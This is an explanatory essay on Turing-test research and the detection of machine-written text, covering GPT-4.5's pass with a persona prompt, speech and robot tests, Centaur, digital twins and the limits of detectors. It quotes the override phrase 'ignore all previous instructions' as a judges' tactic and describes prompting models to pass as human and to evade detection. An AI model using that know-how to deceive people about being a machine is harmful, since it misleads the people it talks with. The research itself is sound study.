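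Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that may make a model abandon its role. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so it isn't certain that the tricks themselves worked. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate human answers to them because they have read a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. French had expected a machine's lack of a body to expose it, but the rating questions he proposed were much odder than these questions, and the experiment doesn't show how models would have handled them.

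Judges mostly explained their choices by the witness's manner. They cited linguistic style in 27 per cent of games and conversational flow in 23 per cent, and many could offer only a gut feeling. The more accurate judges tended to mention how directly a witness dealt with questions, or to pick a witness as human because it didn't know something. A convincing machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge, as Turing expected when he imagined one getting a sum wrong.

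Some of ELIZA's wins came from the same kind of reasoning. Judges who took it for the human said that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. They were comparing each witness with an idea of AI they had formed from polite modern assistants, and the sixty-year-old program didn't fit it. Such ideas change as people meet new chatbots, so the same program might do better or worse in a few years.

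(*PNAS* readers can also check all this for themselves, because the transcripts are public. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of them to test how well AI systems do as judges.)

### Passing and being indistinguishable

GPT-4.5 passed because judges did not pick the human more often than they would have by guessing. But it was not strictly indistinguishable from the human witnesses. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine at that rate. The total variation distance between the two possible seatings of the game is therefore at least about 0.46. The judges had noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

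The judges couldn't have known to reverse their verdicts, because they got no feedback after a round to show that their instincts were misleading them. Reversing verdicts would also have made them less accurate against other machines. Against ELIZA, their accuracy would have fallen from 77 per cent to 23. Reversal only helps a judge who knows roughly what kind of machine is on the other side, and in ordinary life people rarely know that.

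Jones and Bergen point out that people differ from one another too. If two real people competed as witnesses, judges might well favour one of them for her personality or way of writing. A charming student might also win 73 per cent of 254 games, and nobody would conclude that she was a machine. This is a fair defence of the word "pass", but it doesn't make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from the participants as a group, because the student would be distinguishable from them as well. GPT-4.5 may have matched an unusually convincing person, but it did not match a person drawn at random from the pool.

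A win rate near 50 per cent can also look like guessing when it averages two groups that judged differently. Llama's overall rate of 56 per cent combines 45 per cent among the students with 65 per cent online. The online judges clearly favoured the machine. The students may have slightly favoured the human, though 49 wins in 108 games is compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 55 per cent. Students and their witnesses shared a campus, so they could ask about lunch spots and the latest slang, which may explain why they did better. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time.

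### Objections to the result

Judges may miss differences in a five-minute conversation that they would notice over many more replies. The fifteen-minute games only partly settle whether extra time helps. Llama is the only language model that played both lengths with the same persona and the same kind of judge. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 per cent in the five-minute games to 56 per cent in the fifteen-minute games. That fall could easily be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if extra time helped the judges a little, and ELIZA's win rate fell too. Within the fifteen-minute games, however, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

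The judges were also untrained. Their age, their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots had no consistent effect on accuracy in any of the three experiments. This is some evidence that a little familiarity with chatbots isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well specialists who study their habits would do. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback. Practice seems the most promising of these, since judges were wrong about GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time and feedback would have given them many mistakes to learn from.

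Critics also object to the persona because the researchers chose it for the purpose, after trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the combinations that did best. This does not inflate the published win rates, which come from new games with new participants, but the pass belongs to a model with a particular set of instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model with none would fail simply because it admits to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". Their reply is sufficient for anyone worried about impostors online, because an impostor can write a prompt too. The versions with the basic prompt are better evidence of whether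 assistants naturally behave like people, and those lost most of their games.

The human witnesses may also have made it easier for the machines to pass as human. Students took part for course credit and the others for a fee, and some may have typed the bare minimum. Their low effort could explain why GPT-4.5 reached 73 per cent with the persona and not, say, 55, but it can't explain the rise from 36 per cent without the persona, because the same pool of witnesses faced every machine. Jones and Bergen acknowledge a similar possibility, wondering whether people would have equalled the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

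### Other languages and the human voice

Most of this evidence is in American English, which makes up a large share of the text that models learn from. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, whose designers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the model met the researchers' preregistered standard for a pass. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model and the people were alike, though it is good evidence that judges could not easily tell them apart in Finnish.

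Speech has been much harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine systems that listen and talk, including versions of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. 397 people listened to these and to recordings of two people talking, and said whether the second speaker was human. They recognised real people as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The best machine passed as human 31 per cent of the time and the worst 7 per cent.

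The researchers had made things easier for the machines. They told some machines to play a role, such as the speaker's mother discussing an exam grade, and threw out conversations in which the machine said what it was. They also evened out the pauses and left out many human recordings with interruptions, which the machines of the time could not imitate. In ratings of the recordings on 18 qualities, the machines came close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said. But they also had faults, nearly all of which a transcript would have hidden: their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

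Experience with AI did help these listeners, with the most familiar right 78.8 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. Perhaps people learn to hear the telltale features of a synthetic voice, while a persona prompt removes the features that regular users know from typed assistants. The systems date from 2025, however, and later voices may be harder to identify. Machines may be easier to identify if listeners can ask questions, which these could not.

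### Judges who know the person

Two studies from 2026 used judges who knew the person the machine was imitating. In one, *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer supplied about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five imitations of the volunteer from a small language model. Judges then ranked the volunteer's real answer to a question against the imitations' answers. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real answer first more often than any imitation's. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one imitation's answers. The groups were tiny and judged single replies, but the results support the point that the same output can pass with one kind of judge and fail with another.

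Wellyanto and colleagues tested live conversation with a machine that imitated the lead author, who was 29. He gave it an archive of 434,085 messages that he and others had sent between 2013 and 2024, the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the passages most relevant to the conversation and added them to the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been retired. The judges were 20 friends and colleagues who had known him for two to thirteen years. In one round they chatted with him and the machine, without knowing that any machine was involved, and had to say which was him.

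Judges chose the real author over the machine in 13 of 20 games. In ten other games, the machine competed with one of his friends, who was also pretending to be him, and the judge picked the machine in seven. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, so the study doesn't establish that the machine loses to the author or that it beats his friends.

The rules also prevented players from using shared memories, the best way to recognise a friend. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask things like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" When the researchers ran the game with ten groups of three human friends, judges picked the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. Under those rules people can evidently pass for one another quite often, and a judge who could ask about shared memories would probably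 be much better at spotting both human and machine impostors.

The friends' comments show where the imitation was weak. It overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and opening three messages with the same "Yo bruh". When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back as the real author would have. It brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and when the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, the machine did not take up the subject. Yet when the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. The judge in an ordinary Turing test knows that one respondent is a machine, but people without that warning may not look for one, even when the imitation of their old friend is poor.

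### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

The best-known bet on the Turing test sets a much stricter standard. In *Bet 1*, the software entrepreneur Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side for $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which call for three judges, three human competitors the judges don't know, and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four competitors by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial, and a session has at least three trials.

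The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the computer and the three people from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games and gives a judge time to prepare traps, return to earlier answers and check a life story for contradictions. The competitors may invent their histories, but a machine that does so has to keep its story consistent.

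Under this ranking, a computer exactly as convincing as the three people would be equally likely to come in any of the four places, so it would finish in the top two only about half the time, or a little more often with ties. A perfect imitation could therefore lose a trial through bad luck. But Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money for them, and he wins if a computer passes in any of them.

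Kurzweil did not claim to have won the bet after Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. As of April 2026, the bet's listing still showed no winner. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave the computer an 85 per cent chance of passing in time as of October 2025. Jones and Bergen's results make that forecast more plausible than it would have seemed in 2020, but their judges were untrained and had no reason to spend two hours trying to expose the machine.

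### Whether imitation is the right yardstick

People also disagree about what passing the test shows. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who take a pass as a sign of intelligence, people who accept that language models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and people who do not accept that they have passed. Jones and Bergen suggest treating the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, because few judges tried to find out how intelligent it was.

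*The next Turing tests*, an article published in *Science* in August 2026, argues for giving up imitation as the measure of progress in AI. Its seven authors include the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and the psychologist Thomas Griffiths. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, they accept that the test fell out of use as a formal benchmark years ago. They object that its ideal of human-like intelligence still shapes talk of "human-level" and "superhuman" machines, as if all progress could be measured on a single scale.

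They would evaluate AI from three standpoints. "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular job, which need not be a human mix. "Partnership" concerns whether working with the system makes people more capable over time or leaves them dependent and less skilled. "Systemicity" covers the system's wider effects on society, including on people who never use it. A system might do well on all three even if it is obviously a machine, as a chatbot that teaches children fractions could, or do badly on all three despite passing every Turing test.

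The proposal doesn't weaken the evidence that chatbots can pass the Turing test, which remains a direct way to find out whether a stranger online could be a machine. The test is also far easier to score, because a judge's verdict after five minutes is either right or wrong, and the results can be compared with chance. It may take years to find out whether a partnership has left someone more or less capable, and researchers would need to know how that person would have developed without the machine.

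## Whether machines choose, see and move as people do

Besides talking to them, a judge can compare people and machines by how much money they give away, what they notice in a photograph or how quickly they press a button. Researchers often compare averages, but these can match even when the behaviour is completely different. Suppose half of people give a stranger 0 and the other half give 50. A machine that always gives 25 has the same mean, but a judge would detect it every time because no person gives 25. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1.

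A machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to give 0 or 50 also matches the spread of gifts across the population, so no judge could identify it from a single gift. A judge may still be able to identify it from several. If each person is either always generous or always stingy, no individual gives as the machine does, and the judge can identify it the first time it switches. The chance that it gives the same amount five times running is one in sixteen, so after five gifts the best judge is right 97 per cent of the time.

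### Six tasks in language and vision

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) compared people and machines on six tasks. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the procedure in detail.

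In the three language tasks, people and machines wrote a caption for a photograph, named a word that went with a cue word, or held a 24-message conversation. In two of the vision tasks, they named the main colour of an image or listed three things they saw in it. In the third, an eye tracker recorded where people looked in an image, and the machines produced a series of points where a person might look. A judge then saw one answer or one conversation and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. Half the answers came from people and half from machines, and in the main tests the judges got no feedback.

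| Task | Machine answers judged human | Human answers judged human | Judges' accuracy | Trained classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 54% | 67% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 53% | 58% | 53% | Well above judges' |
| Conversation | 53% | 66% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 39% | 55% | 58% | Below judges' |
| Objects | 37% | 53% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 50% | 63% | 57% | 80% |

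Judges mistook the machines for people about half the time in the language and eye-movement tasks, and less often in the colour and object tasks. But they were also poor at recognising people. In the object task, they attributed 47 per cent of real people's answers to a machine.

The classifiers in the last column are simple programs that the researchers trained on answers labelled as human or machine and tested on answers left out of the training. Their scores show how much the judges missed. An accuracy of 58 per cent on objects implies a total variation distance of at least 0.16 between the human and machine answers, and an accuracy of 81 per cent implies at least 0.62. The caption classifier did not use the photographs. The conversation classifier processed one sentence at a time and was more accurate than judges who had read the whole exchange.

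Colours were the exception, since people judged them better than the classifier did. But a version of the classifier that saw only the colour names still did better than chance. The researchers attributed this to the long tail of uncommon answers that people give. A judge who reads one answer at a time can hardly notice how often uncommon answers appear.

Part of the classifiers' advantage came from seeing more examples. In a separate experiment, human judges received feedback, and the researchers retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as those judges saw (40 in the caption task). People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours and about equally well on conversation, but the classifiers kept their lead on word association, objects and eye movements. Feedback helped the human judges only slightly, and the gains were not statistically significant. Expertise seems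 to have helped more. In the language tasks, 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other judges did, though they were no better at recognising human ones.

People and classifiers also differed in which machines they could detect most easily. When two copies of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, talked to each other, judges took them for human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for two real people talking. Yet BlenderBot was the easiest of the chatbots for the classifier to detect. Tuning a machine to fool people may therefore not make it any harder for a program to detect.

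The eye-movement result is weaker evidence about machines than the table suggests, because people have little idea what natural eye movements look like. When the researchers laid eye movements recorded on one image over a different image, judges did no better than chance. They did notice gross faults, catching 82 per cent of the fakes in which the gaze stayed on one random point.

How well a system did a task had little to do with how well it passed as human. The researchers compared how often caption-writing systems fooled judges with their scores on two standard measures of how closely captions resemble reference captions written by people. The system GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP fooled judges more often. Large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT imitated people no better than some older programs built only to write captions. This makes sense if errors count as part of human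 behaviour. If a dog is so well hidden in a picture that most people call it a wolf, a machine that correctly answers "dog" scores higher than one that answers "wolf" but is worse at imitating people.

Many of the systems were old by the time the study came out. The word-association task used Word2Vec, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the newest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, took part mainly in some longer conversations. The averages in the table therefore probably understate what machines of late 2026 could do. When GPT-4o attempted all six tasks without special training, judges' accuracy against it ranged from 44 per cent on objects to 56 per cent on eye movements. On objects, then, judges were slightly more likely to confuse GPT-4o's answers with people's than to tell them apart correctly. Jones and Bergen's judges showed the same tendency more strongly with GPT-4.5.

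The judges in these tests saw only finished answers. In a small live version, judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5, and they identified the machine every time. They did not always identify it when it was a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled, although they grew more accurate as the conversations went on.

### Predicting what people will choose

The tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study end after one answer or one short conversation. Psychologists more often study long series of decisions, in which each choice depends on the result of the previous one. The best-known attempt to imitate people in such experiments is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

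The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, their collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones to train, amounting to 0.15 per cent of its size. They scored the model only on how well it predicted participants' choices, not the instructions around them.

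For the main test, the researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants and scored each model on how improbable it had rated their choices, on average. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a set of cognitive models 0.56. (A cognitive model is a psychologist's formula for one kind of task, with a few adjustable quantities such as how fast people learn.) Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the cognitive models, and it beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The improvement was moderate, and people's choices remained hard to predict.

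Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well in experiments that were not in its training data. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets better than the relevant cognitive model did. It also predicted choices well in a gambling task with three options, although the closest tasks in its training data had two. It predicted answers to logic problems from a law school admission test better than Llama did, although the researchers had kept all logical reasoning out of the training data.

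Predicting a person's next choice is easier than imitating the person, because the model sees their real choices up to that point. The researchers therefore also ran Centaur alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task where people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8, with almost the same spread. In the spaceship game, some people simply repeat whatever paid off last time, while others work out which ship leads to which planet. Centaur's simulated players included both kinds, and mixtures of the two, so it reproduced differences between people that the machine that always gives 25 misses.

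### What Centaur's critics found

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argued that a program can predict people's choices well and still imitate them badly. (AlphaFold is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins well enough for biologists to use it in place of many experiments.) Their example is a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the two swap without warning. A player might stay with the first machine for half of a 100-round game and then move to the second for good. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but if it played the game itself, it would never switch machines.

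When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur in such a game, with the swap after round 50, it adapted only weakly. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that had stopped paying, and in others it wavered between the two as if at random. Llama without Centaur's training predicted choices less accurately but switched in a more lifelike way. This comparison is limited because it used choices generated by a standard formula for learning from rewards, not choices made by live participants. Centaur also made many more errors than real people did in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players have to discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes.

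The two groups of researchers also disagree about the first slot-machine task, in which Centaur's average score had matched people's. People explore more in that task when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they will have more chances to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices left did not affect how much Centaur explored, and that its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's do. Both findings can be correct, because a player can match people's total score while making different choices along the way. A judge who saw only the final scores might therefore miss a difference that could be noticed by watching each round.

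Researchers also dispute whether Centaur understands an experiment's instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks it predicted best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks. When they left only the list of earlier choices, it still did better in two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and does not truly understand instructions.

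The instruction to choose J is a less damaging test than it looks. Centaur had to predict a participant's next choice given the earlier ones, which plainly were not all J, and a person making the same prediction would probably ignore the instruction too. The test that deleted the instructions is better evidence that much of Centaur's success comes from regularities in the choices themselves. But Centaur's predictions were significantly worse in every altered version, so it was making some use of the rest of the text.

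In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models of different sizes on Psych-101. Models with under a billion adjustable numbers, about a hundredth of Centaur's size, predicted the behaviour of new participants in known experiments as well as a model of Centaur's size did, but the larger models were clearly better on tasks with a new structure. This is another reason to treat good results on the original 160 experiments as weak evidence that a machine would choose like a person in a situation it wasn't trained on.

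Centaur can also far outperform people at tasks they find hard. According to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. It could recall far more digits than a person can, so any judge who tested it with a long number would know at once that it was a machine. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more broadly that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thinking and so behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes a task in simple ways.

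Some critics object to Centaur as an explanation of human behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think. This objection matters to psychologists who want a theory of the mind, but it does not show that Centaur imitates people badly.

Supporters still use Centaur as a stand-in for people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the data such models generate as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior". In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories of choice from fifty experiments on Centaur's simulated participants. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with people and found that theories built this way can hold for people as well. A simulator can be useful for suggesting theories even if a long enough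 run of its choices would show that it isn't human.

### Copies of particular people

Centaur imitates participants in general. Predicting what one particular person will do is harder, and developers call a model built to do this a digital twin. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. On questions from a long-running national survey, the models gave the person's own answer about 69 per cent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers only 81 per cent of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85 per cent.

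Dividing in this way is reasonable, since a copy shouldn't be expected to agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. But a program can agree with someone's survey answers without knowing much about her. If 70 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a program that answers yes for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time. In Park and colleagues' study, models that knew only basic facts such as age, gender and race reached about 71 per cent on the adjusted scale, so the interviews raised the score by about fourteen points. The models were worse at predicting how people behaved in games played for money.

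Correlation is a stricter measure because it shows how well a model predicts which people will give higher answers than others. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University reported a much larger set of tests. They built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. The detailed personal information helped somewhat in ranking people against one another but helped little in predicting anyone's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

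A certain loss of variety follows from trying to guess well. If the information about people allows a correlation of $r$ with their answers, the guesses that minimise the average squared error have a standard deviation of only

$$\sigma_{\text{guess}} = r\,\sigma_{\text{people}}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the best guesses are spread only a fifth as widely as people's real answers. A developer could restore the full spread by adding random variation, which would make the twins look much more like real people as a group. But their average squared error would double, because the added variation is unrelated to how the individuals differ. A developer with limited information therefore has to choose between a twin that predicts its owner as well as possible and a set of twins that could pass for a real population.

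More data about behaviour may reduce the problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, which researchers at Peking University trained both to predict individuals and to match the distribution of answers in a population. They trained and tested it on 288,307 records of people and about 1.4 million decisions. Chiron predicted individuals up to 28.4 per cent better than leading general-purpose models, and its errors in estimating the size of experimental effects were 82 to 94 per cent smaller. The first figure is the largest relative gain, so the predictions could still be fairly weak. For example, a gain of that size would raise a correlation of 0.2 to only 0.26. The second figure concerns groups, in which individual quirks largely cancel out.

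Binz and colleagues similarly found that personal details barely improved predictions in psychology experiments. Part of the reason is probably that a person's age or politics has little bearing on which of two slot machines she tries next.

### Bodies and timing

Imitating human movement poses many of the same problems, and the main one is matching how much a person's movements vary. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on might take 0.4 seconds on average, but some presses will be faster and a few much slower. A robot that takes exactly 0.4 seconds every time matches that average but is as easy to detect as the machine that always gives 25.

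The neuroscientists Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska used this fact in a nonverbal Turing test, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Each participant sat beside iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, and the two did a button-pressing task together. Sometimes a program controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes another participant did from a different room. The person beside the robot had to say which. The program's reaction times varied within the human range but did not follow the pattern of human reaction times.

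Participants recognised the human operator more often than chance. When the program was in control, they did no better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that the robot had passed. As in the two-party tests of chatbots, this falls short of indistinguishability, because participants still recognised the human operator more often than they mistook the program for one. The experiment suggests that a plausible range of timing is enough to leave people unsure. A computer that recorded every press could compare the whole pattern of times with a person's, and with enough presses it would detect the difference.

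A judge can also try to tell people from machines by touch. In a test that Guy Avraham and colleagues published in 2012, a person held a stylus attached to a robotic arm and shook hands through it, sometimes with another person and sometimes with a program. One of the two most convincing programs used a tit-for-tat method, copying its partner's movements back to them. It could seem human partly because its movements came from the human judging it. The method would fail if the judge held still and waited for the other party to begin.

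These experiments reduce movement to a button or a single stylus, and hide the rest of the body or make it irrelevant. Recent humanoid robots have their whole bodies on view, yet some have briefly passed as human on video. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented IRON, a robot that walked across a stage so smoothly that many viewers online suspected a person was inside. The company responded by publicly cutting open the covering on the robot's leg to show the machinery. The viewers' mistake is evidence only about short videos of a figure walking in a full-body suit, which can hide differences that would be obvious to someone standing beside the robot, such as the noise of its motors or the feel of its hand.

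For a similar reason, rehearsed performances are limited evidence. Robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts with children on China's televised New Year gala in February 2026, including kicks and somersaults that most of the audience could not do. But in a fixed routine the developers choose every movement in advance, and nobody watching can ask for a different one. A judge with the freedom of Turing's interrogator could test the robot on tasks it had not rehearsed, such as untangling a necklace or catching a wet bar of soap.

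Household work is closer to that kind of test, because no two kitchens are alike. When the company 1X began taking orders for its home robot Neo in October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched it fetch water from a fridge and take about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, so its decisions were human, but its clumsy body gave it away as a machine.

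## How machines can still be identified by statistics, labels and credentials

A program can detect small differences between human and machine text more reliably by labelling many messages from one account and going with the majority. Suppose it labels a message correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its errors on different messages are independent. The majority label will be right about 85 per cent of the time with 25 messages, and about 98 per cent of the time with 101. The trained classifiers that beat most human judges in Zhang and colleagues' tests did so without combining results in this way, since they worked on one answer or sentence at a time.

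Messages from one author are not independent, however. An accountant who writes stiff, correct prose does so in every email, so a detector that mistakes her first email for a machine's will probably misjudge the next twenty too. Suppose the detector is right about 70 per cent of the messages from four-fifths of authors, but only 20 per cent of those from the remaining fifth. Its average is still 60 per cent. A majority vote over 101 messages from each author will be right about nearly everyone in the larger group and wrong about nearly everyone in the smaller one, so its accuracy stops rising at 80 per cent. More emails from the accountant only make the wrong verdict look more certain. A detector that could compare her emails with ones she wrote before chatbots existed might avoid the mistake.

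### How good a detector can be

Most detectors give each text a score, and their users must choose a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine texts but also wrongly flags more human ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold, and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC, is also the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

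Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the total variation distance between human and machine text limits the AUROC of every detector:

$$AUROC \le \tfrac{1}{2} + TV - \tfrac{1}{2}TV^2.$$

The proof uses the definition of TV, which implies that the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. A detector that flags a share $x$ of human texts therefore catches at most $\min(x + TV, 1)$ of machine texts. The area under this upper bound, as $x$ runs from 0 to 1, is the expression on the right.

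The machine that answers "fine" too often is at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 from people. At that distance the AUROC cannot exceed 0.68, and for this machine it is only 0.60 because half of all pairs of answers tie. Accusing students of cheating requires a far larger distance. For a detector to catch 90 per cent of machine-written essays while flagging only 1 per cent of human ones, the TV between the two kinds of essay must be at least 0.89.

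Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder as models improve and write more like people. They estimated the distance between web pages and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that it shrank as the models grew. To make the calculation possible, they replaced every piece of text with one of five codes, so the estimate covers only coarse patterns. The GPT-2 models had also received only basic training. Binz and colleagues found that the further training that turns a model into an assistant makes it less like people, so a more capable chatbot is not necessarily harder to detect.

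Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a judge often has more than one text. As the number of independent texts grows, the distance between a human collection and a machine one approaches 1 exponentially fast, however small it is for a single text. If the distance for a single text is $\delta$, reaching an AUROC of $\epsilon$ takes a number of texts of the order of

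$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Halving the distance between the human and machine distributions quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart, as with Tulsiani's coins. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when the detector had two passages from the same source instead of one.

They also extended the result to texts that depend on one another, which raises the number needed but keeps it finite. The extension assumes that the collection contains independent groups of sentences, such as paragraphs on different topics. The accountant's emails don't meet this assumption because they all share her style.

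The two results are compatible, and which one matters more depends on how much text the judge has. A social media company can examine a year of posts from an account, while a teacher may have only one essay. Real detectors also fall short of the best possible one, so extra text does not always help them. On the Jones and Bergen transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench*, the accuracy of the commercial detector GPTZero did not rise steadily with conversation length, but varied between 79 and 100 per cent.

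### Programs and practised readers

Social media posts are a hard case because they are short. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine language models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies. When they used the usual method of describing the user to the model, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. After they tuned the models to sound more like the users, it was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4 to 0.6 for a single sentence.

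The most persistent differences between the machines and people were in emotional tone and rudeness. Models with only basic training were harder to detect than versions trained to follow instructions, which agrees with Binz and colleagues' results. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no more human-like than much smaller ones. When the researchers chose replies for their human style, those replies were also further in meaning from what the real user had written. Most of the models tested were small ones that anyone can download, so the study is weaker evidence about the leading chatbots of late 2026.

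People can also learn to recognise machine-written text, at least in longer pieces. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by chatbots given the same headlines. Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, caught 57 per cent of the machine articles but also flagged about half of the human ones. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often wrote or edited with chatbots caught 93 per cent and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent, with no training or feedback.

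The five then read 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had altered to make them harder to detect. Individually, they caught between 59 and 97 per cent of the machine articles, but their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300. The arithmetic is the same as for a detector that votes over many messages, except that the votes came from different readers. The vote worked so well because the readers noticed different things and therefore made different mistakes. One reader caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that came out during the study, but was outvoted by the others.

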